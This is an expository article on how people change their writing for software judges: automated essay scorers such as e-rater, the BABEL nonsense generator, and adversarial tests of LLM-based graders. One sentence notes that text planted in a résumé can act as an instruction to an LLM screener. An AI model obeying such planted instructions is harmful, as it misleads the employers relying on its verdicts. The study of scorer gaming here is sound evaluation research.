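# How people reshape their writing when machines are the audience

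## What a machine reader is and why writers respond to it

A machine reader is software that scores, ranks, filters or summarises a text, with consequences for the person who wrote it. Schools use such software to grade essays, search engines to order web pages, employers to sort applications, investors to go through company reports, and online platforms to find posts that break their rules. A spelling checker on the writer's own computer is not a machine reader, because its results have no such consequences.

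People who know or suspect that software will judge their text often write it differently. Such software is a "reader" only in a loose sense, because many of these programs do nothing that a teacher or an editor would recognise as reading. Problems start when they measure something different from what a person would look for.

### What the evaluator wants and what the software measures

Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut, who worked on computer grading of essays in the 1960s, named the two sides of that gap in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. He called the quality a human judge cares about a "trin", from "intrinsic", and the thing a computer counts in its place a "prox", from "approximation". His example of a trin was aptness of word choice, and its prox was the proportion of uncommon words, which the program found by checking each word against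 a list of common ones.

The usual names today are criterion and proxy. The criterion is what the evaluator wants to know, such as how well a student writes. A proxy is a measurable feature that stands in for the criterion, such as essay length. Length is a plausible proxy because human raters also tend to give longer essays higher scores, as Education Week (1995) noted in an account of Page's later software.

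Adaptation is any change a writer makes because of what they think the machine reader rewards. A student who adds a paragraph after hearing that long essays score well has adapted. If the paragraph supplies evidence that the argument lacked, the score rises and the writing gets better, so the adaptation is an improvement. If it repeats the introduction in other words, the score rises but the writing doesn't get better, so the adaptation is gaming. The student may also be wrong about the software, in which case the extra paragraph doesn't raise the score.

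These definitions depend on what happened to the text, not on the writer's motives. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies online platforms, doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between honest and strategic signals, and calls the distinction "arbitrary but conventional" in *Algorithmically recognizable* (2017). His example is a website where the American columnist Dan Savage gave Senator Rick Santorum's surname an obscene new meaning. Savage put the senator's name in the page's metadata, the descriptive tags that indexing software extracts, and his readers linked to the site. The site was the top Google result for "Santorum" for nearly a decade. The campaign was coordinated, but the people linking were real and wanted others to see the page. As the joke spread, some searchers were presumably looking for it.

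Gillespie's doubt is strongest where people disagree about the criterion. Most teachers could say roughly what an essay test is for. But people can disagree about whether the most relevant page about a senator is his biography or a notorious joke about him, because they disagree about what "relevant" means. Until they agree on that, "gaming" has no settled meaning.

### Five kinds of machine reader

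A feature counter counts features of a text and computes a score from the counts. Page's team started with 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12, each judged by at least four teachers. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards. The program counted or calculated 30 features, including commas, prepositions, spelling errors and average word length. A standard regression then found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' judgements. The weighted scores correlated with those judgements at .71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Average word length alone reached .51. On 138 essays not used to set the weights, the program's scores agreed with those of four human judges about as well as the judges' scores agreed with one another.

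Yet the program largely ignored the order of words, as Page acknowledged. An essay with its sentences shuffled would have had nearly the same counts and so received nearly the same grade. And because the program was trained to predict teachers' grades, it could not measure writing ability any better than those grades did.

Much of the information a search ranker uses is not in the text it ranks. "We do not understand documents. We fake it," Google (2023) told its staff in slides that became public through an American antitrust case, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. The Department of Justice's exhibit list dates the slides to December 2016. In them, Google explained that it records how people react to a document, treats a good reaction as a sign of a good document, and uses the record to serve the next person who searches. In another internal document, which the Department of Justice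 published as a trial exhibit, Google (2023) called learning from search logs "the main mechanism behind ranking".

Such a ranker misses whatever the reactions don't show. New, recently changed and rarely shown pages have little history, as the slides acknowledge. Clicks are also ambiguous, because someone who clicks on three results has probably found none of them satisfactory. The text itself now counts for more than it did in 2016. Search Engine Roundtable (2025), covering a court ruling in the case, described a Google ranking model called RankEmbed BERT that combines 70 days of search logs with scores from human raters and has strong natural-language understanding.

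Word-list sentiment tools use only the text, counting how often it contains words that someone has listed as signs of a quality, usually positive or negative tone. Page's paper describes a similar early method, in which Jack Hiller listed words and phrases that marked vague or opinionated writing and found that they were associated with lower grades. Counting words is fast and anyone can inspect the method, but it misses whatever depends on the surrounding words. "We made a loss" and "we avoided a loss" contain the same negative word, so a plain count treats them alike. A writer who knows the list can also replace a negative word without changing the bad news it describes.

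A trained classifier doesn't need anyone to write the list. Developers collect examples that people have labelled, such as spam and legitimate mail, and a learning procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The model then gives each new text a probability of belonging to one class or the other. Page's program also learned from labelled examples, but people chose its 30 features, whereas a modern classifier can pick up combinations of words that nobody thought to look for. It doesn't learn why people chose the labels, so if the spam in its examples often mentioned prizes, it may give a legitimate letter about a school prize a higher probability of being spam.

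Unusual texts cause a related problem. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out that a relationship measured in ordinary cases may fail when the proxy takes extreme values. A writer who tries to get the highest possible score is moving toward those extremes.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on text and can write and evaluate it. It processes a whole text in order, together with an instruction, such as a request to grade an essay for clarity. Unlike a word count, it can detect a negation or a gap in an argument and produce reasons for its grade. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* reports that Google is rethinking its search systems from the ground up, with a bigger role for LLMs.

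An LLM that receives only a résumé cannot check whether the applicant did what the résumé claims. Its verdict can change with the wording of its instructions or with features of style unrelated to the criterion it is applying. Because the LLM receives its instructions and the résumé as one stream of text, a sentence planted in the résumé can work as an instruction.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

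Well before most of this software existed, social scientists had described how proxies become unreliable when people use them to make decisions. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a paper first given in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people try to use it for control. His example was central banks, which targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most closely, only for the relationship to break down. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in the same decade. As quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant, he wrote that the more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, the more it is exposed to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Applied to essays, Goodhart's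 law predicts that length will stop indicating good writing once students know that longer essays score higher, and Campbell's law predicts that schools will also start to teach padding.

Both laws predict that a proxy will lose value under pressure, but not how much, how quickly, or whether the evaluator can recover it. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that his law was a humorous aside based on "some limited empirical observation", and that others made it a serious part of social science. The popular wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997 and is more absolute than Goodhart's "will tend to". Manheim and Garrabrant tie the size of the effect to how hard people push on the proxy. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, show in a formal model that the distortion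 shrinks as manipulation becomes harder, and that an evaluator who knows how hard it is can correct for the distortion. Only evidence from the particular case can show whether a proxy under pressure has been ruined, slightly weakened, or repaired.

### What is new about writing for software

Writers respond to machine readers because the machine's verdict decides who gets the grade, the interview or the audience. Gillespie says people make themselves "algorithmically recognizable" as a result. He also insists that the habit is old. Press officers write releases in a form journalists can use, and campaigners stage events that will provide pictures for television. Exam candidates have long studied the tastes of a known examiner.

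In *Writing for Algorithmic Audiences*, John Gallagher (2017), who teaches writing, treats software as one more audience. He compares Google's ranking algorithm to a community with its own conventions, which a writer may follow for the rewards or ignore. He notices an irony in Google's advice that site owners write primarily for users and not for search engines. Anyone who follows that advice in order to rank higher is still adapting to the machine.

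Four things might still set the newer practice apart. The first is that software can apply a fixed rule, which makes the rule worth studying. Human examiners disagree with one another. In Page's test, the correlations among the five judges, including the computer, ranged only from .44 to .61, so a trick that pleased one teacher might not have worked on the next. But a program's rule stays fixed only until the next update, and Gallagher warns that programmers can change an algorithm without notice. With LLMs the rule is even less stable, since the same model can grade the same text differently on two occasions.

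The scale of machine reading is easier to establish. Google handles a billion searches a day, according to its slides. A discovery about a dominant search engine can therefore help many more writers than a discovery about one examiner, which helps only a few candidates. That makes it worth selling, and Gillespie describes the industry that grew up to do so.

Writers can also test a machine reader repeatedly. A web writer can change a title, check the page's position and change it again, whereas a student can't hand the same examiner forty drafts. Gallagher thinks writers have to work this way, revising based on what they discover. But this requires feedback, and a job applicant who receives only a rejection learns almost nothing about the software that may have produced it.

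The absence of a human reader probably matters most. An examiner can mark down padding even if the marking scheme never mentions it, but software that does not measure padding lets it through, and it goes unpenalised if no person sees the essay afterwards. With search results, a person does eventually read the page and may leave at once, so human judgment still has some effect. If this is right, gaming should do the most damage where software decides alone.

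None of these conditions is unique to machines. A national examination with a strict marking scheme and thousands of scripts also applies a fixed rule on a large scale, and its markers may read so fast that they hardly count as human readers in the relevant sense. The difference is one of degree and varies from one machine reader to the next.

Every case raises three questions: what writers changed, whether the change improved their score, rank or outcome, and how it affected the text's value to the people who read it or rely on it. Each question needs different evidence. Comparing texts from before and after the software arrived can show that the writing changed, but showing that the change helped the writer takes a trial with the software itself or a record of its decisions. The question about value is the hardest to answer because it needs a judgement of the text that does not come from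 the machine whose score the writer was trying to raise.

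## What writers believe the machine wants

Few writers see the rules a machine will use to score their work, so they guess what will score well, and even a wrong guess can change what they write. Job seekers act on beliefs about applicant tracking systems, the software that stores and sorts applications, and students act on warnings about AI detectors. They often cannot check whether those beliefs or warnings are accurate.

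Researchers can study writers' beliefs about what the software wants separately from the software. They give everyone the same task and vary only what they say about who will judge the result. If they assign the announcements at random and the two groups write differently, the announcement caused the difference, because the software has not yet done anything.

### Describing oneself to an AI assessor

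Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report 12 studies with a total of 13,342 participants. They expected people to think of AI as good at logic and poor at feeling, conclude that it rewards analytical candidates, and present themselves as more analytical. They call the result the "AI assessment effect".

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Half read that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and half that a person would. Participants rated how far they agreed with analytical statements ("I would figure things out logically") and intuitive ones ("I would go by what felt good to me"). The researchers did not tell them what the task was, so that it would not favour either approach. On a seven-point scale, the AI group averaged 6.00 on the analytical statements, against 5.59 for the human group, and 4.20 on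 the intuitive statements, against 4.82.

Both gaps are a little over 0.4 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread), which is a moderate effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the AI group would be the more analytical about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

A later study of 1,166 people, chosen to match the American population in age, gender and ethnicity, found a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference. The gap was larger among younger people, but this could be chance, because the researchers checked more than a dozen traits and the age result was only modestly significant.

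People answering questions about an imaginary college have nothing at stake, and they might behave differently if they did. Goergen and colleagues therefore offered 1,789 online workers the chance to join an exclusive research pool and told them, truthfully, that a ranking task would decide who got in. Each person ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The positions of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 18 for an even mix, and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median total was 18 for people who expected a human judge and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places. The effect persisted with real stakes, but it was small.

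Evidence from actual job applicants points the same way but is weaker. The researchers advertised one event-planning job twice on the freelancing site Upwork, once with an AI assessor and once with a human one. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical), and averaged 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the human. But the researchers could not guarantee random assignment, and they told applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which encouraged them to adapt. In a separate survey of 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment firm's game-based test, those who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was assessing them also reported adjusting their behaviour more, though the correlation was only 0.12.

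### Testing the belief itself

People may answer more analytically for an AI because they believe it values analysis, or because the mention of an algorithm puts them in a logical frame of mind. In the college study, participants also rated how much they thought their assessor valued analytical over intuitive attributes. The ratings were 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human, a far larger gap than in the participants' self-descriptions. This belief could statistically account for 0.30 of the 0.41-point rise in analytical answers. But the researchers only measured the belief, so something else might have raised both the belief and the analytical answers.

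They then tried to change people's expectations about the algorithm. They repeated the ranking task with 2,321 people and added a third group, who first had to write down why their expectations might be wrong. The median was 18 for the ordinary AI group and 20 for both the third group and the group with a human judge. In another experiment, some participants wrote down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Their median was 21, slightly less analytical than the human group's 20, while the ordinary AI group's was 19.

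This is good evidence that the belief matters, but it has two weaknesses. In the first experiment, 196 people dropped out of the group that had to do the writing exercise, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups, so those who stayed may have been unusually cooperative. The second exercise also comes close to telling participants which answer to give.

Employers often announce that software will screen candidates first and a person will make the final decision. With 2,330 participants, Goergen and colleagues found that this arrangement produced a median of 19, compared with 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone, so adding a human decision weakened the effect but did not remove it.

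### Would different people get the job?

In a study from the paper, 1,138 people described their approach to tasks twice, at least four days apart, and some had a different kind of assessor the second time. The researchers imagined an employer who wanted candidates above 6 on the seven-point analytical scale. At that cut-off, 27% of participants would be selected with an AI assessor but not with a human one. This figure is easy to misread because the employer was hypothetical and nobody was actually selected for a job.

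The researchers found similar patterns at other cut-offs. Still, people who switched assessors averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human, so many scores are close to the cut-off of 6, and a half-point shift moves many people across it. The figure also counts changes in only one direction. Some people would presumably have passed only with the human, since people rarely answer a questionnaire identically twice.

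An employer with ten vacancies hires the top ten candidates, not everyone above a cutoff score. If every candidate's score rises by half a point, the same ten still rank highest. Selection changes only when some candidates' scores shift more than others, and the 27% figure doesn't isolate that effect.

In the same study, people who described themselves with no assessor averaged 5.42 in the first round, compared with 5.60 for those with a human assessor and 5.85 for those with an AI assessor. Both assessed groups polished their answers a little, but the AI group's average was more than twice as far from that of the group with no assessor. This is a better reason for concern, because if the answers given without an assessor are more honest, an employer who announces AI assessment learns less about the candidates.

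Goergen and colleagues note that the belief behind the candidates' shift may be mistaken, since AI systems are getting better at detecting and interpreting emotion. A nurse who plays down her warmth would hurt her chances if the software scores warmth. Laws in Illinois and New York City already require employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring. But telling candidates only that AI is involved could prompt them to guess what it values without correcting a wrong guess.

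### Writing captions for ChatGPT

Ticking boxes and ranking adjectives involve little writing. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had people write real text, then had both human and AI judges grade all of it.

In November 2024, the researchers recruited 208 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. About half expected ChatGPT to grade them and half expected a graduate student, and a line on the screen reminded them which. Everyone knew the judge would look for captions that were interesting, effortful and accurate. A caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar. Participants competed only with others who had the same judge, so it didn't matter whether they thought ChatGPT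 would grade leniently.

The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions than the other group (an average of 251 characters against 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds against 94). They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group. Pasting explains the difference in time, which disappears when pasted and typed captions are compared separately, but it doesn't explain the difference in length.

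ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and three graduate students then graded every caption out of nine. ChatGPT gave an average of 6.32 to captions by people who expected a human judge and 6.05 to captions by people who expected ChatGPT. The graduate students instead gave the group expecting ChatGPT the higher average, 5.07 versus 4.97, although that difference came from only two of the three.

Pasting explains part of the disagreement, because the students gave higher grades to captions with pasted text, and the ChatGPT group had twice as many of those. Length matters too, since an extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point from the students but only half a point from ChatGPT. At the students' rate, the ChatGPT group's extra 22 characters should have put them about 0.22 points ahead. They were only 0.10 ahead, so for captions of equal length they were about 0.12 behind. The same calculation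 with ChatGPT's grades puts them about 0.38 behind. Almog and colleagues estimate the shortfall at between 12.1% and 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on the grader.

The evidence that people wrote worse for ChatGPT depends more on ChatGPT's grades than on the students'. When the researchers compared pasted captions with pasted ones and typed with typed, without adjusting for length, the students' grades did not differ significantly between the groups, while ChatGPT still gave the human group higher grades. Adjusting for length makes sense if the extra words are padding, but if they describe more of the picture, the adjustment removes a real merit from the comparison.

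Almog and colleagues suspect that the groups wrote differently because people expected a human grader to prefer something short and polished. If so, participants were wrong about length, which the human graders rewarded more than ChatGPT did. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not ask participants what they thought either judge wanted.

Motivation is a rival explanation. Participants rated how happy a high score from their judge made them, apart from the money. Those with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5, and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09. The first group may have taken more care because a person's approval meant more to them. Embarrassment could explain the pasting, since someone who lets a chatbot write a caption may expect disapproval from a person but not from software. Pasted text isn't proof of chatbot use, and only 13 of the 208 participants said they had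 used a tool like ChatGPT. When the researchers offered participants a dollar for correctly predicting whether an AI detector would flag any of their captions, 29 predicted that it would.

### Messages to chatbots

People also adjust their writing for a machine when it isn't being graded. To get a useful answer from a chatbot, they choose what to include based on what they think it can use.

Unlike the captions, reports in one medical experiment were shorter when written for a machine. Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues asked 500 people to write simulated reports of an unusual headache and flu-like symptoms for either a chatbot or a doctor. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), reports for the doctor averaged 255.6 characters and reports for the chatbot 228.7. The chatbot reports were also less suitable for judging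 how urgently the patient needed care, even when the writer had the symptoms at the time.

People wrote about 22 characters more for an AI when describing a photograph and about 27 fewer when describing an illness, so there is no general habit of writing more or less for machines. Kunde suggests that people write less about an illness because many expect AI to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular about them. A patient who believes this has little reason to include those details. He and Reis also mention privacy and doubts about the software's competence. Any of these could produce a shorter report.

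Shorter or blunter messages don't always contain less information. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages customers sent to human service agents with those sent to an LLM chatbot, using another LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score each message. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar, but the two sets did not differ significantly in clarity or in how much useful information they contained.

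This was not an experiment, so the chatbot may have served different kinds of customers, or customers with different problems. Zhang and Yu do describe earlier research comparing chat services that disclosed their use of human agents with services that concealed it. Customers who knew about the humans wrote more words and more complex sentences, mainly because they cared about the impression they made.

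Zhang and Yu's test suggests that being blunt with a customer service chatbot does little harm. They trained a model on messages to human agents to identify what customers wanted, then had an LLM rewrite the blunter chatbot messages in the style of those messages. Accuracy fell by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting blurred useful cues. In other settings, a user who thinks tone makes no difference to a machine may be wrong. Earlier work summarised in *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) found that rude prompts lowered the performance of language models, while extra politeness did not reliably raise it.

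The cleanest but smallest comparison is *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), in which 27 programming students had two tutoring sessions by text chat, one with a "human" tutor and one with an "AI" tutor. The same human tutor answered in both. In interviews, some students said they had written more casually to the human and more explicitly to the AI, because they had different expectations of how well each would understand them. Some also felt pressure not to ask the human too many questions. These are the students' own accounts, which may differ from what they typed.

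### Habits that do not depend on the reader

People in conversation pick up one another's wording, largely without noticing, so not everything in a message reflects a belief about who will read it. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) looked for this habit in real ChatGPT conversations by measuring how much more likely someone was to use a word when the other party had just used it. People echoed ChatGPT roughly as much as they echo each other. For a set of common nouns, the increase averaged about 14 percentage points when people wrote to ChatGPT, compared with about 13 in everyday conversations between people and about 10 in technical support chats.

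That fits the other findings if writers adjust what they consciously think about, such as courtesy or detail, but not their automatic habits. Researchers could then find a large change or almost none, depending on which features of the text they count.

A label can change what people write even when they don't believe it. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports an experiment in which people revealed more to a chatbot introduced as human, although almost all of them knew it was a chatbot. At the MIT Media Lab, researchers gave 148 people feedback from the same LLM during a creative coding tutorial and attributed it either to an AI or to a human. Participants who sensed a human presence worked harder, but those who did not find the human label credible put in less time and effort than those who had an honest AI label.

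Most of these experiments use the same method and draw participants from the same population. Many of the participants take online studies for money, and they may be quicker than most people to work out what an assessor wants. A student applying to a real college has more reason than they do to adapt and to find out what the college is looking for.

The beliefs also reflect the systems of their time. Blevins studied conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the caption writers had the ChatGPT of late 2024 in mind. People who have since used much better systems may no longer assume that software cannot recognize intuition or needs everything spelled out. Such a belief may be easy to change. In the ranking experiment, writing down one reason why an algorithm might understand emotion reversed the effect.

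## Coaching students for automated essay scorers

Educational Testing Service (ETS) is the American organisation that produces the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, and TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. It has published the features that its essay-scoring software, e-rater, measures. Any coaching school can read about them, so students preparing for a big essay test have to guess less than the people who wrote captions for ChatGPT did.

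Test designers call the skill they want to measure the construct. A construct-irrelevant strategy raises the score without that skill, as when a student memorises a paragraph that fits any topic. Plenty of evidence shows that such strategies can inflate automated essay scores, but there is much less evidence on whether students use them.

### How e-rater turns an essay into a score

*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version of e-rater that scores essays on ten features. Four are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. To measure the fifth, organisation, the software labels the parts of the essay, such as thesis, main point and supporting idea, and compares them with a five-paragraph model that has an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion. An essay loses marks for a missing part but gains none for a fourth main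 point. The sixth feature, development, is the average length of the parts. Two more measure how rare and how long the words are, and the last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays on the same topic at each score level.

As with Page's program, the weights for these features come from a regression on essays that people have graded, though e-rater's developers can also set weights by judgement. A new essay's score is the weighted sum of its features, rescaled so that e-rater's scores have the same average and spread as a human rater's. Other automated essay scorers also learn their weights from human-graded essays (Barkaoui and Woodworth, 2023).

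Organisation and development generally had the largest weights. The two topic-vocabulary features together had only about 15% of the weight, and ETS later left them out of its GRE model so that one formula could score every topic. That saved money, but it also meant that a coach needed only one formula for all topics.

Attali and Burstein tried to keep the features independent of essay length because, they write, a program that only counts words can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, but would clearly not be a valid test of writing. Length still affects the error rates slightly, because the software adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words. A flawless 500-word essay therefore has a rate of 1 in 500, and a flawless 200-word essay has a worse rate of 1 in 200.

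Length and rare words predict human grades because someone who writes easily gets more done in half an hour, and someone who reads a lot knows more words. But a student can add words without writing any better. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Les Perelman, a retired director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares these measures to a house full of books, which probably belongs to a keen reader but could also have been filled by an interior decorator buying books by the foot.

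The proxies carry some information as long as nobody is faking them. ETS's *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (2014), a collection of research summaries, describes a study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students who took the essay test and also submitted two pieces of coursework. Trained raters graded the coursework, and those grades correlated only modestly with scores on the test essays, at .24 for e-rater and .31 for a single human reader.

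### Inviting people to beat the software

ETS tested this weakness in *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001). The 27 participants, who included undergraduates, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists, received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. For each topic, ETS asked them to write one essay that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer was attempting, graded the 63 essays on the usual scale of 1 to 6.

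Writers expected e-rater to overrate 30 essays, and it scored 26 of them above the readers' average. Six of those gaps were only half a point, which could be ordinary disagreement, since the two readers gave identical grades only about half the time. The other 20 were a point or more, including three of at least three points. The writers had less success getting e-rater to underrate essays, managing it in 10 of 24 attempts.

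Writers produced the largest scoring gaps with the crudest trick, repeating the same paragraphs several times. Others rambled or argued badly while using relevant words and complex sentences. According to an annotated bibliography in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement from the National Council of Teachers of English, some underrated essays had subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

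In the study of 1,700 students, e-rater came within a point of human raters 93% of the time, compared with 65% on the essays written to fool it. The drop roughly measures how much informed gaming can reduce a scorer's agreement with human raters, but the writers were mostly experts who had the manual. ETS responded by adding filters that catch repetition, and in high-stakes tests the flagged essays typically go to a person.

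### The BABEL generator

Perelman had heard defenders of automated essay scoring say that experts could fool the software but students could not. To see whether something less intelligent than any student could fool it, he and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL) in four weekly meetings in 2014. BABEL takes up to three keywords and produces pages of roughly grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One opening paragraph includes the words "Mankind will always proclaim noesis".

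Perelman submitted the generated essays to a practice website where e-rater graded GRE essays for a fee. *BABEL Generator* lists the scores for 38 essays, which got 16 sixes, 18 fives and four fours. All four fours went to essays of under 540 words. Of the 16 sixes, 14 went to essays of more than 950 words, though three essays of over 980 words got fives. Perelman contrasts these scores with those of Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address, which got twos and threes when a leading advocate of automated scoring ran it through several early programs.

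Fancy vocabulary alone seems to affect scores much less. In an experiment by other ETS researchers, software replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The test is mild, as he says, but it is closer than BABEL to what a candidate with a memorised word list could do.

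In ETS's reply, *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 topics and ran them through a 2014 version of e-rater. Most got a four or a five, and the existing filters flagged none of them. The researchers then trained a classifier on e-rater's features to separate BABEL essays from real ones with similar scores. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays that were not in its training data.

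BABEL's essays were easy to tell from real ones because nobody writes like BABEL. The two sets did not overlap at all on the measure of rare vocabulary. E-rater had overrated the nonsense because it uses a weighted sum, which gives more credit for a more extreme value, however implausible. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this danger of trusting a proxy far outside the range in which anyone has checked it.

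To check whether their detector would also flag honest candidates, Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests. It flagged 90, according to their breakdown by task (the abstract gives 76, which is the count for only one of the five tasks). Human raters had already given all but one of the 90 the lowest grade or judged them unscorable.

Perelman wrote that the new detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no candidate could use the generator in an examination room. He had built the generator to show that the score didn't depend on meaning. He was worried about coached students who pad their essays and memorise long words, and he predicted that the detector would miss them.

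The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Cahill and colleagues also thought a student was unlikely to write anything like a BABEL essay, and they said an essay with only a little nonsense might be harder to catch. They doubted it would score as well, though, and Perelman didn't test his prediction. His criticism of the scoring formula is stronger. A 2016 version of e-rater still gave fives to nearly all the nonsense essays on one English-proficiency task. The detector keeps those essays from being scored, but it doesn't make the formula any more sensitive to meaning.

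### Do students try?

When ETS researchers compared human and machine scores across groups of GRE candidates, e-rater scored issue essays from China higher than human raters did, by as much as 0.60 standard deviations. In a passage that Perelman quotes, ETS researchers wrote that one possible explanation was coaching schools that have students memorise "large chunks of text". A human rater who recognises such a passage may mark it down as slightly off topic, whereas e-rater gives credit for its good grammar and clear structure.

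Perelman has another explanation for the same gap. By the estimates he cites, ETS's software misses more than half of the errors in words such as "a" and "the", which could favour native speakers of Mandarin even if they had memorised nothing. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the gap in average scores how much each contributes. Searching for passages that many candidates share would test for memorisation more directly.

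Templates are also older than the software. In 1983, Kenneth Bruffee described a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which students used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Those students were writing for human readers, so a template doesn't prove that a student was writing for a machine. The readers noticed the pattern because they saw the essays together, but a scorer that processes each essay separately can't detect it.

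Some advice is aimed at the software. *A few more e-rater notes*, an undated post on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, estimates how much memorised text could raise a score under a TOEFL rule that averaged one human score with e-rater's. A second person scored the essay only if the two scores were at least 1.5 points apart on a five-point scale. If memorised text lifted e-rater's score almost that far above the human's, the average for that essay would rise by about 0.75 points. The average across the section's two tasks would rise by half as much, or roughly 2.25 points on the section's 30-point scale.

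That is an upper limit, because it assumes memorised text can add nearly 1.5 points to the machine's score. The post shows how closely coaches study the rules, but not how many students follow such advice or what they gain from it.

If coaching does work, it may also be unfair. NCTE argues that a scorer that can be gamed separates students by whether they know the tricks. Perelman adds that ETS told GRE candidates that scoring emphasised critical thinking over grammar, and those who couldn't afford a coach had little reason to doubt it.

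### What a human reader changes

How much students can gain by gaming the scorer depends heavily on how the testing company combines the human and machine scores. According to its 2014 account of the GRE, ETS used e-rater only to check the human reader. If the two scores were within half a point, the human score stood. If they were further apart, a second person read the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human scores. A padded essay that got a three from the reader and a five from e-rater would therefore go to another reader, and the five would not be included in the final score. ETS chose this arrangement after finding the gaps between groups of candidates. It expected more than 40% of essays to still need a second human reading.

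By 2020, according to Perelman, ETS's website described a different rule, under which the final score was the average of the human and machine scores when they closely agreed. If "closely" still meant within half a point, a candidate who gamed the machine could gain at most a quarter of a point on an essay without triggering another reading.

A human reader protects the test only by paying attention to content. ETS found that adding topic vocabulary to its model barely improved the prediction of human grades, with the correlation rising from .76 to .79 for GRE argument essays. ETS concluded that content had little influence on how people graded these essays. NCTE makes the harsher charge that testing companies train raters to score like computers.

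ETS's conclusion doesn't quite follow from its numbers. In honest essays, good form and good content tend to go together, so a model that measures only form can predict grades even if the raters care about both. The two don't go together in an essay with perfect form and no content, and Cahill and colleagues expected human raters to score BABEL essays much lower than e-rater did. A memorised introduction to a passable essay is harder to spot, particularly for a rater with many essays to grade.

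Some education authorities have decided to keep human readers. Australia planned to have software mark the writing in its national tests for pupils in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9 by 2020, then postponed the plan indefinitely. Perelman helped persuade the ministers' council to postpone it, so he is a campaigner on this question as well as a researcher. ETS has a commercial interest in defending its own product.

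### Graders built on language models

Padding can fool even a scorer built on a modern neural network, though an LLM ought to be harder to fool because it can respond to what an essay says. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, tested a scorer built on a transformer, the type of network that underlies LLMs. Pasting in a second copy of the essay, a cruder version of the trick from 2001, raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

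The same trick failed on a newer system. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, studied a test in which students read about a workplace or classroom conflict and write a short answer about how to handle it. The scoring system uses GPT-5 models to identify signs of skills such as collaboration, then a regression to convert those signs into a score from 1 to 5. They altered 545 real answers and scored them again. Duplicating the text of each answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but barely changed the average, which was 3.12. Rewriting the answers in much more difficult language raised the average only to 3.22.

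Adding a memorised sentence promising to act "in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" did slightly better, raising the average to 3.28. The scores also became less spread out, which suggests that weaker answers gained more, though strong answers near the top of the scale had little room to rise.

Walsh and Ivan also paired answers with the wrong questions. The average score fell to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same one. They consider this a heavy penalty, which it is for a good student, but a weak student whose own answer would score 1.5 might do better by reciting a stock answer about collaboration whenever a question seems to test that skill.

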